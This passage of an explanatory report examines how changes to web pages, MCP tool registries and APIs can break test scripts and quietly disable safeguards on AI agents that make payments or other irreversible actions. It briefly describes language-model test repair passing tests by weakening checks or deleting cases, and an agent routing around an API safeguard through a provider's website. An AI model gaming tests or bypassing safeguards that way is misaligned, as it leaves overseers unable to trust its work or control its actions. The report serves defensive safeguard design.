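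For safeguards, the record should also include whether the site admitted, challenged or blocked the agent, because an evaluator can keep the browser and account the same but can't control the score a bot defence gives them. Recruiting real users avoids some of the artificiality of test accounts, but it is slow and loses data. Only 193 of the 437 people who sent prices to the Instacart audit supplied records complete enough to use. The volunteers also stopped before paying, so they didn't test the step that a purchase safeguard has to catch.

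## How did interface changes break test scripts and office automation?

Software teams dealt with changing interfaces long before AI agents existed. They test websites with scripts that click buttons and fill in forms as a user would. Companies use similar programs, known as robotic process automation (RPA), to do repetitive office work such as copying data between applications. Both kinds of program use locators to find buttons and fields, and can fail when an interface changes. Researchers have counted these failures in real software, and their counts are the closest available evidence on how surface-level rules break.

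### One locator on a changing page

Selenium IDE, a common tool for recording tests, stores each step of a script as an action (such as typing), a locator that finds the page element to act on, and sometimes a value (such as the text to type). Robotic process automation (RPA) works in much the same way. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on an AI agent for desktop software, says that commercial RPA tools replay recorded mouse movements, keystrokes or rule-based scripts, guided by surface cues such as window titles and areas of pixels.

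Suppose a test script for a shop uses this locator:

`//form/button[text()="Place order"]`

It finds any button that sits directly inside a form and whose text is "Place order". The table shows what happens to the script if the shop makes one change to the original page.

| Change to the page | What the locator finds | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| The label becomes "Buy now" | nothing | stops with an error |
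| The button moves from the bottom of the form to the top | the right button | carries on |
| A new layout box wraps the button, which looks the same | nothing, because the button is no longer directly inside the form | stops with an error |
| A second form with its own "Place order" button appears higher up | both buttons | clicks the first, which is the wrong one |

The last row follows from how Selenium searches a page. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2022) explains that Selenium's search command returns the first matching element and raises an error only if nothing matches.

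### How often test scripts break

In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) studied 453 versions of eight web applications. Hammoudi recorded tests on the first version of each application and ran them on each later version in turn, noting and repairing every breakage before moving to the next. There were 1,065 breakages, or about 2.4 per new version, in test suites that ended up with 36 to 57 tests each. Hammoudi also published the work as a peer-reviewed paper with Rothermel and Tonella.

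| Cause of the breakage | Share |
|---|---|
| Locator: an attribute such as an ID or name no longer matched | 44.5% |
| Locator: the element's place in the page's hierarchy changed | 12.3% |
| Locator: the element's number among similar elements changed | 10.9% |
| Locator: the element's text changed | 5.9% |
| Input values, such as an option missing from a list | 15.2% |
| Pop-up boxes | 5.0% |
| Page reloads | 3.6% |
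| Session time limits | 2.6% |

Locators caused 73.6% of the breakages. Text accounted for only a small share, but this doesn't prove that button labels are stable, because the share also depends on how often Selenium IDE used text in its locators.

Some of these scripts did the wrong thing before they stopped. In one of Hammoudi's examples, a developer removes the name field from a form, so a locator that finds elements by position selects "Female" instead of "Male". The script stops only later, when an expected warning doesn't appear. If the wrong element had been a payment button, the script would have made the payment before it stopped.

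For *Visual Web Test Repair* (2018), Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah ran 2,672 tests across successive releases of four applications. They collected 733 locator breakages, cases where a test script could no longer find the right page element. In about 95% of them, the locator found nothing and the test stopped at once. In 30 or 38 cases (the paper gives both figures), it found the wrong element, and in at least a third of those the test continued and stopped at a later step. In the contact manager AddressBook, for example, a script typed a company's name into the nickname field.

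Stocco and colleagues also define a silent breakage, in which the test neither stops nor fails but no longer does what its author intended. They recorded none, but this is weak evidence that silent breakages are rare, because they collected breakages that came up as the tests ran, and a tester can find a silent one only by checking what the test did.

A more recent study, *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It searched 359 open-source projects that use the newer test tools Cypress and Playwright, and found 9,572 edits to locators. For 580 edits from four projects, the researchers restored the old locator and reran the test, which failed in 449 cases (77%). One project supplied more than half of these, and without it the failure rate is 62%. The researchers classed the other 131 edits as unnecessary because the test still passed, but a test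 can also pass when its old locator matches the wrong element.

### Locators designed to last

Developers can make locators last longer by choosing which page attributes to base them on. *Robula+* (Leotta, Stocco and Ricca, 2016) presents a program that writes locators from attributes that tend to be distinctive and stable, such as an ID or a name. It reduced breakage by 90% compared with absolute locators and by 63% compared with Selenium IDE's locators. *Sidereal* (Leotta, Ricca and Tonella, 2021) presents a later program that learns from an application's past versions which attributes tend to change. On 611 locators in six applications, it reduced breakage by 55% compared with Robula+.

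These gains look smaller on large public websites. Nass and colleagues took 598 elements from the home pages of 40 of the most visited sites in the United States and tried to find each one in a version one to five years newer. Absolute locators failed for 79% of the elements, Selenium IDE locators for 47% and Robula+ locators for 35%. Robula+ therefore failed 55% less often than absolute locators and 24% less often than Selenium IDE. The researchers chose only elements they could recognise in both versions, so these failure rates leave out the hardest cases.

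Stocco and colleagues tried using an element's appearance instead. Their tool, Vista, saves an image of each element while the test still works. If a locator later finds nothing, Vista searches for the image on the new page, then on neighbouring pages. If there is still no match, it suggests deleting the step. Vista correctly repaired 81% of the 733 breakages, compared with 57% for a method that used only the page's HTML.

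Vista also checks the image when the locator finds an element, so it can detect a wrong match. It corrected 25 of 30 wrong matches, while the HTML method corrected none. But it can fail after a redesign, for example when a text button becomes an icon.

### What is known about RPA

Robotic process automation (RPA) has a similar maintenance problem. According to *UFO2*, changes as small as reordering buttons or relabelling a menu can silently break an RPA script. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025), a survey, adds that skilled staff spend considerable time readjusting scripts after updates. This evidence is less exact than the evidence for test scripts because neither paper measures these effects.

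*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) calls maintenance a typical problem for organizations with many RPA programs, or bots. It proposes tracking how much a bot's processing time varies from case to case, which might reveal a bot that is malfunctioning without raising an error. This doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with Hammoudi's. The rates for test scripts may not apply to RPA, which *UFO2* describes as largely confined to narrow, repetitive work in stable environments.

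### Self-healing locators

A self-healing locator looks for a replacement when it can't find its original target. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a tool that stores several ways to recognise each element. For an "Add to Bag" button, these include the alternative label "Add to cart" and several likely attribute names. When the saved locator fails, the tool discards it, searches the page again for that one element, saves whatever it finds and retries the click. This takes three to five seconds. If it finds nothing, the step fails and the tool takes a screenshot. Because the tool saves the replacement, a wrong match could be reused in later runs.

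Other tools choose the closest match. Similo, the program that Nass and colleagues developed, compares 14 properties of the old element with those of every element on the new page. It scores each comparison from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight for how stable the property tends to be, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + … + *w*₁₄ × *s*₁₄

Here *s* is the similarity of a property and *w* is its weight. Similo selects the element with the highest score. It failed for 12% of the 598 elements, about a third of Robula+'s failure rate.

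A simplified example from the shopping site AliExpress, with four equally weighted properties, shows how the method can choose the wrong link. The site had renamed its "Home & Garden" link to "Home".

| Property | Similarity of "Home Improvement" (wrong) | Similarity of "Home" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of element | 1 | 1 |
| Text | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Path from the top of the page | 0.89 | 0.91 |
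| Path from the nearest ID | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Total | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Similo always returns an element, even if the right one isn't on the page, unless its user sets a minimum score. In this case, any minimum high enough to reject the wrong link would also have rejected the right one.

Language models are better at interpreting labels. *Improving web element localization by using a large language model* (Nass, Alégroth and Feldt, 2023) tested a method in which an improved version of Similo picked the ten closest candidates and GPT-4 chose among them. On 804 elements from 48 sites, the improved Similo alone chose the wrong element 70 times (8.7%), and the combination 40 times (5.0%). In 13 of those 40 cases, GPT-4 could not have chosen correctly because the right element wasn't among the ten. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 5% is out of date, but a newer model given only the same shortlist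 would have the same limit.

Duplicate text on a page can also cause test repair tools to choose the wrong element. *Understanding and Enhancing Attribute Prioritization in Fixing Web UI Tests with LLMs* (Xu, Li and Tan, 2023) describes a page with two elements that both read "Unknown user". An older repair tool chose the first, which was wrong, while ChatGPT also compared their positions and sizes and chose correctly.

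Repair tools also have trouble detecting that an element no longer exists. In the tests by Stocco and colleagues, 21 breakages involved an element that developers had removed. In seven of these, both repair methods offered a wrong element as a replacement.

In *Industrial Replication of COLOR*, Taha, Papadakis and Muller (2026) followed 4,471 test runs in daily use at a company over 133 days. Their repair tool suggested a fix for every broken locator it captured, and its first suggestion was right in most cases. It had trouble with elements that have few attributes or attributes that keep changing.

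A passing test doesn't prove that a repair was right. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of language models that write and repair tests, some repaired tests passed only because the system had weakened what they checked or deleted a test case. A developer who lets a model repair a safeguard's tests runs the same risk, because the easiest way to make a failing test pass is to drop the requirement that the agent ask the user.

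### Why a safeguard fails more quietly than a script

A script can't click when its locator finds nothing. Many safeguards, by contrast, intervene only when they find a match, so when they find none, the agent goes ahead.

A safeguard can fail to find the "Place order" button if the shop changes the button's label or puts a new layout box around it, even though the new box leaves the page looking the same. If the shop adds a second button and the safeguard checks only the first match, an agent can click the original button without asking.

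About 95% of the breakages that Stocco and colleagues collected came from locators that found nothing. Each one stopped a test and gave a tester a reason to investigate. In a safeguard that acts only when a locator finds a match, the same breakages would produce no error, which makes the most common kind of script breakage the most dangerous kind for such a safeguard.

A developer can reverse this by having the safeguard stop the agent unless it recognises the action as harmless. A broken locator then causes a false alarm, which someone will notice. The drawback is a burst of needless prompts whenever a site changes its harmless buttons. This design also doesn't prevent wrong matches, since a closest-match rule could match a new payment button to an old harmless one.

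### Does this apply to agents that read each page afresh?

Many AI agents read the current page instead of relying on a saved locator, so a new label or layout box doesn't necessarily stop them. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that one such testing agent recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script.

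The comparison with scripts therefore applies to a safeguard with a fixed rule, but not to the agent. A script stops when its locator fails, whereas an agent can keep working after its safeguard has failed. If the 67% applied to purchases, and 100 page changes each disabled a fixed rule and would have stopped a script, the agent would continue without a check after about 67 of them.

A safeguard that also reads each page afresh has no saved locator for an interface change to break. It can still misjudge a button, as GPT-4 did in 5% of cases, and a misjudgement raises no error. The GPT-4 experiment is only a rough guide, because it tested whether a model could find a known element on a home page, not whether it could recognise a dangerous action at a checkout.

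Research on locators also can't show what happens when a button stays the same but its effect changes, because every locator in these studies would still find the button and be counted as successful.

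## How quickly do APIs and agent tools change?

Many agents call APIs or tools directly instead of through a web page. Providers often describe these interfaces in public files and keep old versions of those files, so researchers can count changes more exactly than on websites. But a service can change while its public description stays the same. None of the studies that counted API or tool changes tested a safeguard.

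### The official MCP registry over 89 days

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue of servers that offer tools to agents. Each record gives a server's name, its version, a description of at most 100 characters, and usually a package to install or a web address to connect to. The record doesn't list the server's tools, which an application gets from the running server.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 observations of the registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in that time, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it at some point. For each observation, Bharti hashed each server's whole record and, separately, its description. If a hash differed from the earlier one, that record or description had changed.

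Over a 30-day period, 11.9% of the records present at the start changed at least once. The share was stable across three non-overlapping periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Descriptions changed in only 3.3% of records. The shares for longer periods are less certain, because the 89-day figure comes from a few overlapping groups of servers from the registry's early weeks.

Most changes came from a small group of servers. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed over at least ten intervals, 75.2% never changed. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, and the most active 1% accounted for 27%.

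### Why the daily rate is misleading

On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed. An obvious way to estimate the share that changes in a month is to compound this rate:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

That is three times the measured share, and the error grows over longer periods.

| Period | Records changed, by compounding | Records changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
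| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

Compounding a daily rate of change assumes that every server is equally likely to change each day, regardless of whether it changed before. Suppose 15 of 1,000 servers change every day for 30 days. If the same 15 change each day, only 1.5% of servers have changed by the end of the month. If a random 15 change each day, the share is about 36%, and if no server changes twice, it is 45%. In Bharti's data, 15,805 changes came from 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each.

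The daily rate is still useful for estimating how many changes a team will have to examine, but it poorly predicts how many of the team's servers still match the versions it tested. A team that compounded the rate would expect 36 of 100 records to have changed after a month, when about 12 would have. It might also retest a server that changes daily on the same schedule as one that has never changed.

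### Rechecking the servers that changed before

Because changes are so concentrated, a developer with limited time might recheck only the servers that have changed most often. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their first 44 days of history and checking which ones changed later. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught 26% of the known servers whose records changed, about five times as many as rechecking a random 5%. But when Bharti ranked servers by changes to their descriptions, rechecking the top 5% would have caught only 19.3% of later description changes among known servers, or 21.5% with 60 days of history.

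Past changes help predict future ones. Bharti split the study period in half and found that 13.8% of servers that had changed their description in the first half did so again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers (5.0%) had ever changed their description, and a 5% budget of 609 checks covered almost all of them.

A rough calculation shows why this limits the policy to catching about 20% of changes. Among 1,000 servers, about 50 have changed their description before, and 13.8% of those, or about 7, will change it again. Of the other 950, 2.8%, or about 27, will change theirs for the first time. Rechecking all 50 servers with a history of changes therefore catches only about 7 of 34 changes. Rechecking more servers would catch more, but the remaining servers have no earlier changes by which to rank them.

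The ranking also leaves out servers that join the registry later, so the policy caught only about 9–12% of all servers whose descriptions changed. New servers' descriptions also change more often. Among 5,594 servers that Bharti followed from their arrival, description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth. The registry also grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, according to Afsar (2026) in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*.

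Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, which would have meant about 39 checks a day in the last month of the study. Bharti also recommends regularly sweeping the whole registry to cover new servers and any changes the first method missed. A weekly sweep would take about 2,700 checks a day.

Rechecking helps only if the checker reads current data. Bharti runs a commercial scanner that judges servers by their descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) referred to text that the registry no longer showed. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry. The figures come from one system, and Bharti hasn't released its data. A safeguard test can go wrong in the same way if it uses a snapshot that is already out of date.

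### What publishers changed

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers a longer period in the same registry. Its August 2026 census includes 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, packages or web addresses between versions.

Kraishan sorts these changes into three types, and one server can have all three. An additive change offers something new alongside the old, and 21.0% of the servers had one. A breaking change withdraws a package or an address, and 15.7% had one. A silent change keeps the identifiers the same but alters the meaning or destination, and 40.6% had at least one.

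The 40.6% overstates the risk to safeguards because it consists mostly of rewritten descriptions. Kraishan counts every rewrite as silent, so a spelling correction counts as much as a change of purpose. A change of host is more serious because a safeguard that trusts a server by name would keep trusting it after the move, even if someone else now ran it. In the census, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved their web address to a different host, and the protocol did not notify applications that had already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine.

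The 51.1% counts only servers with more than one version, so it isn't directly comparable with Bharti's finding that three-quarters of servers never changed. Of all 21,643 servers, 21% changed, close to the 25% in Bharti's study. The match is only approximate because the two studies cover different periods and count slightly different things.

Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was 0 days. Together with Bharti's figures for new servers, this suggests that publishers often correct a record soon after publishing it. A developer who waits a few weeks before testing a new server can probably avoid many of these changes.

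### What the registry doesn't show

Neither study had data on servers' live tool lists or how their tools behaved. The registry doesn't version tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 records contains one. The operator of a remote server can therefore add a second payment tool or change a default without changing the registry record. The descriptions of 861 servers provide some evidence of changes because they include a tool count. During Bharti's study, those counts rose 248 times and fell 17 times, and one went from 8 to 27 in a day.

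Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, notes that a registry version applies to a whole server, so a publisher can't give a single tool its own version. Lane also catalogued 61,097 tools, 58,937 of which had a written description. Language models rely on these descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a publisher who rewrites one can change what an agent does. A program that compares only schemas won't detect the change.

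An unchanged record may also belong to a server that no longer works. Lane found that 59.5% of servers had published only one version. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 (48.8%) started and answered, 150 failed to do so, and 53 needed credentials. Some of the failures may have been temporary, since Afsar did not retry.

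Remote servers also appear and disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers found on the internet in July 2026 (41.6%) were absent three days later. A missing server usually causes an error, so this kind of change is rarely silent.

Changes to the tools themselves are easier to see in published code. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, compared versions of 515 servers and found that developers had later modified or deprecated 54.6% of the initial tools. This share covers each server's whole version history, so it isn't comparable with the 30-day figures.

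The closest measurement of live behaviour comes from *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 16 published servers and sent the same test inputs to 59 read-only tools eleven times over eleven weeks. They kept each server at one exact version and removed details that normally vary, such as timestamps, before comparing responses. Even so, seven tools (12%) began to respond differently, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the same version.

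With so few tools, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 23%, and it should be wider because tools on the same server may change together. A different response doesn't always mean that the tool works differently, since a search tool may find new results. The experiment also left out tools that pay, send or delete. Those tools may be just as likely to change behaviour while their version number stays the same, but no one has measured how often they do.

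### Breaking changes in ordinary web APIs

Web APIs have a longer recorded history than agent tools. Many developers describe these APIs in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists an API's operations and their schemas, and keep the files on GitHub.

Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022), in *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?*, tracked the descriptions of 41,627 APIs. Over the recorded history, developers removed 14.7% of the operations without first deprecating them (marking them as operations that clients should stop using). Such removals occurred in 24.6% of the APIs. Developers deprecated an operation and later removed it in only 0.6% of the APIs.

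These removals may overstate how often public APIs break. The median time from an operation's creation to its removal was 9.5 days, which suggests that many of the removed operations were early drafts. The files don't show whether anyone was using the API yet. Developers also reversed 10.9% of removals, typically after about two days, so a safeguard tester who deletes the tests for a removed operation may soon need them again.

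A later study, *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024), examined 3,075 APIs that had released at least one new version. It sorted 506,273 changes by whether each would break a program that used the API. For about a third, the answer depended on how strictly the program checks what it receives. Between 588 (19%) and 927 (30%) of the APIs never made a breaking change, depending on whether all or none of these uncertain changes are counted as breaking. The study included only APIs with at least ten recorded edits, so it probably overstates how often a typical API changes.

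All of these APIs used semantic versioning, a convention in which the version number indicates the kind of change. Only a major release is supposed to break existing programs. The table gives the share of releases with at least one breaking change, counting the uncertain changes as harmless.

| Type of release | Example | What it should contain | Releases with a breaking change |
|---|---|---|---|
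| Major | 1.4.2 to 2.0.0 | incompatible changes | 54% |
| Minor | 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 | new features | 50% |
| Patch | 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 | bug fixes | 51% |

The type of release is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it contains a breaking change. Minor and patch releases made up 91% of the releases in the table with breaking changes because they are far more common than major releases.

*A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) found a similar lack of warning earlier. It identified 251 API versions with breaking changes, and in 87.3% of cases the previous version hadn't marked anything as deprecated. Most of the APIs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so the figure may reflect Microsoft's practice more than web APIs in general.

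Breaking changes are the easiest to detect by comparing files, but additions may matter more for a safeguard because they cause no error and can open an untested route. Serbout and Pautasso found that the most common non-breaking change was adding a path, the address under which an API groups its operations, and they recorded 37,928 of these additions.

### How unstable APIs affected an agent benchmark

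Agent researchers met this problem early with ToolBench, a benchmark that tested language models on a large collection of real online APIs. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called these APIs again for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because it refused authorization. This figure doesn't measure how quickly APIs change, because some failures came from errors in the benchmark's copy of the documentation.

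Guo and colleagues also reran four of the methods that ToolBench had evaluated, and all four scored lower than they had months earlier. The drop was partly due to the scoring. ToolBench used the language model GPT-3.5 as its judge, and the pass rate varied from 31.5% to 37.5% in repeated runs of the same method on the same tasks. To isolate the effect of failing APIs, the researchers switched to a more stable scoring method. Success rates fell considerably when they made up to half of the working tools return an error.

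StableToolBench, a replacement for ToolBench, first looks for a stored response to the same API call. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 imitates the API using its documentation. The system saves the new response and reuses it in later runs.

Using stored API responses makes agents' scores comparable over time, because the responses stay the same when the real APIs change. A safeguard test that used them would have the same weakness as a test on any other snapshot.

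## What notice do API providers give, and should it trigger a retest?

Large API providers publish rules on how much notice they give before a change that would break existing programs. Many other providers give no notice, and even strict rules tend to allow changes without notice if the API still accepts old calls. A developer who retests a safeguard only after receiving a notice will therefore miss some changes that matter.

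### How a call gets its version

A provider that runs old and new versions of an API side by side needs a way to match each call to a version. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, puts the version in the request's URL and names versions by date, so 2026-04 is the version from April 2026. GitHub, which hosts software, also names versions by date, but it uses a header, a labelled line sent with a request or response. According to GitHub's *API Versions*, a program asks for the March 2026 version by sending `X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10`.

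The payments company Stripe gives each customer's account a default API version. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* explains that this version applies to any call that doesn't specify another, and that customers can change it in their dashboard. Changing that setting could alter how an agent's calls behave without any change to the agent's code. Stripe recommends specifying the version in every request.

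Developers can also call Stripe through an SDK (software development kit), a library for a programming language. Recent SDKs use the API version that was current when Stripe released them, and Stripe advises against overriding that version in Java, Go and .NET. A routine library update can therefore move an agent to a new API version, which is a reason to retest its safeguards.

In an earlier study of 7,114 APIs, Serbout and Pautasso found 55 formats for version names, although 85% of the APIs consistently used names in the style of semantic versioning.

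### What Stripe, GitHub and Shopify promise

| | Stripe | GitHub | Shopify |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions | monthly, two a year with breaking changes | no stated schedule | every three months |
| How long a version lasts | no stated limit | at least 24 months after the next version | at least 12 months |
| Compatible changes | include new optional fields and allowed values | include new operations, optional fields and allowed values, in every supported version | none within a stable version |
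| A call to an expired version | no stated rule | gets an error | gets a later version |

Stripe's *Versioning* describes two major releases a year, each starting with a version that contains breaking changes. The other monthly versions contain only compatible changes. Stripe's *How SDK versioning works* lists new optional parameters and new allowed values as compatible.

GitHub adds compatible changes to every supported version, so an API can change while its version name stays the same. When GitHub introduced version 2022-11-28 in *To infinity and beyond* (2022), it promised another version within a few months, but the next one didn't come until March 2026. Under its current policy, GitHub could have added any number of operations in that time without changing the version's name. GitHub may also change an existing version without notice to fix a serious security problem.

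A call that names an expired version of GitHub's API fails with the error "410 Gone", but a call that names no version gets no such error. It currently uses version 2022-11-28, and after support for that version ends on 10 March 2028, it will use the next oldest supported version. GitHub warns that calls that name no version may start to behave differently.

Shopify answers calls to expired API versions with a later version, a practice it calls falling forward. A call that names 2025-10 got that version until 16 October 2026. It now gets 2026-01, the oldest version still available, and will get 2026-04 from 16 January 2027. An agent whose code still names 2025-10 therefore gets a new version every three months. Its calls produce an error only if they use something the later version no longer accepts.

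Shopify reports the API version it used for each call in the response's `X-Shopify-API-Version` header. A developer can compare this with the requested version, but only after Shopify has carried out the call. An agent can avoid this problem by checking the header on a read request before making an irreversible request to the same API.

Shopify gives notice through its changelog and alerts in the developer's dashboard. But some of its APIs, including the Ajax API, the Catalog API and the Shop Pay Wallet, have no versions and may change at any time.

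Developers should save the documentation for the version they test. In late 2022, a user named RBatColumbus asked on Shopify's forum for the documentation of an expired API version, to compare it with the current one. The reply in the thread, *Is the older version of Shopify API*, was that Shopify no longer had it.

### What the Deprecation and Sunset headers promise

Most of these notices are written for people. Two standard headers let a server give notice to the calling program as well. The response below uses the dates from an example by Dalal and Wilde (2025), in *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field*:

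```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Deprecation: @1688169599
Sunset: Sun, 30 Jun 2024 23:59:59 GMT
```

The first line means that the call succeeded. The Deprecation header gives the date from which the provider discourages use of the resource, which is whatever the URL identifies, such as a list of orders. The date is written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is the last second of 30 June 2023. The Sunset header gives the date on which the provider expects the resource to stop responding, here a year later.

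Deprecation itself doesn't change how a resource behaves, but under the standard, developers must no longer assume the behaviour will stay the same once the deprecation date has passed. Earlier test results for a safeguard therefore become less reliable from that date, even if every call still succeeds.

The date in a Sunset header is only a hint. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) explains that the provider may move or withdraw the date, and that the resource may disappear earlier or remain available later. The header also doesn't indicate what will happen afterwards. Calls may fail, or the server may redirect them to another address. A program that follows redirects automatically could then start using a replacement that nobody has tested.

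A Sunset header doesn't always mean an API is changing. Wilde gives the example of a pending shopping order that will disappear unless the customer confirms it in time. A monitor that treated every Sunset header as the end of an API version would raise false alarms about orders like this.

Both headers normally apply only to the resource that returned them. A provider may decide that a header on the API's home document covers the whole API, but an agent that never requests that document won't receive the notice. An agent that reaches an API through an MCP tool may not see the headers unless the tool passes them on.

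A program can also miss a notice because of its format. GitHub's documentation shows a Deprecation header with a written-out date, like the one in the Sunset header, which a program that accepts only the 2025 standard's format couldn't read. GitHub began using the headers before that standard was published. Stoplight's *Deprecating API Endpoints* reproduces a GitHub response with a deprecation date of 1 February 2020 and a sunset date exactly a year later.

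### How many providers give notice

Very few providers include these headers in their published API descriptions. API Evangelist's *Deprecation* reports on a catalogue of 119,030 description files from 26,641 providers. Three of those providers declare the Deprecation header and six declare Sunset. More may send the headers, because a server can send one that its description leaves out, and the catalogue doesn't measure live responses.

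Legal requirements seem to affect how API providers handle changes. API Evangelist's *Versioning & Lifecycle* lists 122 providers that declare `x-v`, a header for choosing a version that Australian rules make mandatory. European payment rules require banks to give third parties notice and a testing period before changing an interface, according to API Evangelist's *Sunset*. Banks can meet that requirement without using a header, so an agent's developer may still have to read the notices.

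The studies of API descriptions by Di Lauro and colleagues and by Yasmin and colleagues, covered in the previous section, found that providers gave little notice of any kind and seldom deprecated parts of an API before removing them.

Yasmin and colleagues also examined 219 APIs that did mention deprecation, using descriptions from 2019. Of these, 214 never gave a removal date. Only three included a warning in their responses to programs. Jira and Kubernetes used a header, and NBA Stats used an error message. The researchers couldn't check for notices sent by email, and their study predates the 2025 standard for the Deprecation header.

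Small breaking changes were less likely to come with notice than large ones. Among versions that made breaking changes without an earlier deprecation, 73.5% affected fewer than ten operations, compared with 47% of versions that followed a deprecation. For a safeguard, a change to one operation can matter more than a change to a hundred if that one operation makes payments.

Version numbers don't make up for the missing notices. Serbout and Pautasso found at least one definite breaking change in 2,148 APIs, but developers always marked such changes with a new major version in only 517 of them (24%). In 1,211 APIs, developers removed at least one path without deprecating it. These removals occurred in 1,463 releases, 81% of which were minor or patch releases, which shouldn't break existing programs.

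### Why notices of breaking changes aren't enough

API providers classify a change by whether existing programs will keep working. A safeguard can fail even if every program keeps working, so the decision to retest should depend on whether the change lets the agent do something the safeguard wasn't tested on, or removes information the safeguard relies on.

Some changes that providers regard as compatible can widen what an agent may do. Rapyd's *Versioning for API Methods*, from a payments company, lists such changes as generally nonbreaking, including a new default value, a larger range for a number and a required field that becomes optional. Montonio's *API changes*, from another payments company, states that compatible changes such as new endpoints and optional parameters will come "without advance notice".

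In December 2025, Stripe stopped requiring identity information when a program creates an account token, and its changelog labelled the change non-breaking. Programs that still send the information aren't affected. But a safeguard that relied on Stripe to reject calls without it would have lost that protection.

A compatible change can also remove information from a response. Suppose an API marks subscriptions with an optional "recurring" field, and a safeguard asks the user only when it sees that field. If the provider removes the field, the responses are still valid, but the safeguard stops asking. Serbout and Pautasso class removing an optional response field as non-breaking, and they counted 34,172 such removals in 826 of the 3,075 APIs they studied (27%).

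Additions are even more common, with 1,343 of the APIs (44%) gaining at least one new optional request parameter. Most of these parameters probably have nothing to do with irreversible actions, but a developer can't know that without checking. On Stripe's schedule, a developer who looked only at releases with breaking changes would skip about 10 of the 12 versions released each year.

### Which signals should trigger a retest

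The table suggests a response to each kind of signal. These suggestions are judgements based on the policies and studies above, not results from an experiment with safeguards.

| Signal | What to test | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new version is available | Compare the schemas now. Rerun all tests before moving to the new version. | Continue on the old version |
| A field appears in the current version | Compare the schemas. Rerun selected tests, covering operations that accept or return the field. | Continue, but without using the new field |
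| The provider announces a deprecation | Compare the schema with the replacement's. Rerun selected tests on the deprecation date and regularly after it. | Continue while the tests pass |
| A sunset date is near | Rerun all tests on the replacement. | Suspend irreversible actions on the sunset date if the tests haven't passed |
| The version has expired | Rerun all tests on the version that now answers. | Suspend irreversible actions until the tests pass |
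| An MCP server reports a new tool list | Compare the tool definitions. Rerun selected tests, covering changed tools and the agent's choice between tools. | Suspend new and changed tools |

A new API version doesn't require an immediate retest if the agent can stay on the old one. Staying works best with a provider like Shopify, which promises that a stable version won't change while it is supported. GitHub can add to old versions, so a developer who stays on one still has to watch for additions.

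An expired API version calls for the strictest response because the agent may already be using an untested one. Suspending the action still makes sense if the provider returns an error instead, because an agent that gets "410 Gone" may try to complete its task another way, such as through the provider's website, where its API safeguard doesn't apply.

Rerunning a test once after a deprecation isn't enough, because the provider may change the behaviour at any point after the deprecation date. Few providers send notice, so regular tests are also necessary when none arrives. Comparing schemas can't replace these tests, because a service can behave differently under the same schema.

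When a new tool prompts an MCP notification, the retest should cover that tool and tasks in which the agent has to choose between it and the old ones. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed fields in the tools they offered to a language model, added outdated examples to the descriptions, and added extra tools with similar descriptions. The extra tools caused most of the additional errors. The experiment measured whether the model made the right call, not whether a safeguard stopped a wrong one, but it suggests that a new tool can affect how an agent uses the old ones.

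## How can an accepted API call come to have a different effect?

A service can accept the same call before and after a change, yet do something different with it. In the simplest case, the call leaves out a field and the provider has changed that field's default value. A provider can also change the code that carries out a call without changing the call's format. Either way, the call succeeds, so no error signals the change.

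### A repository that should have been private

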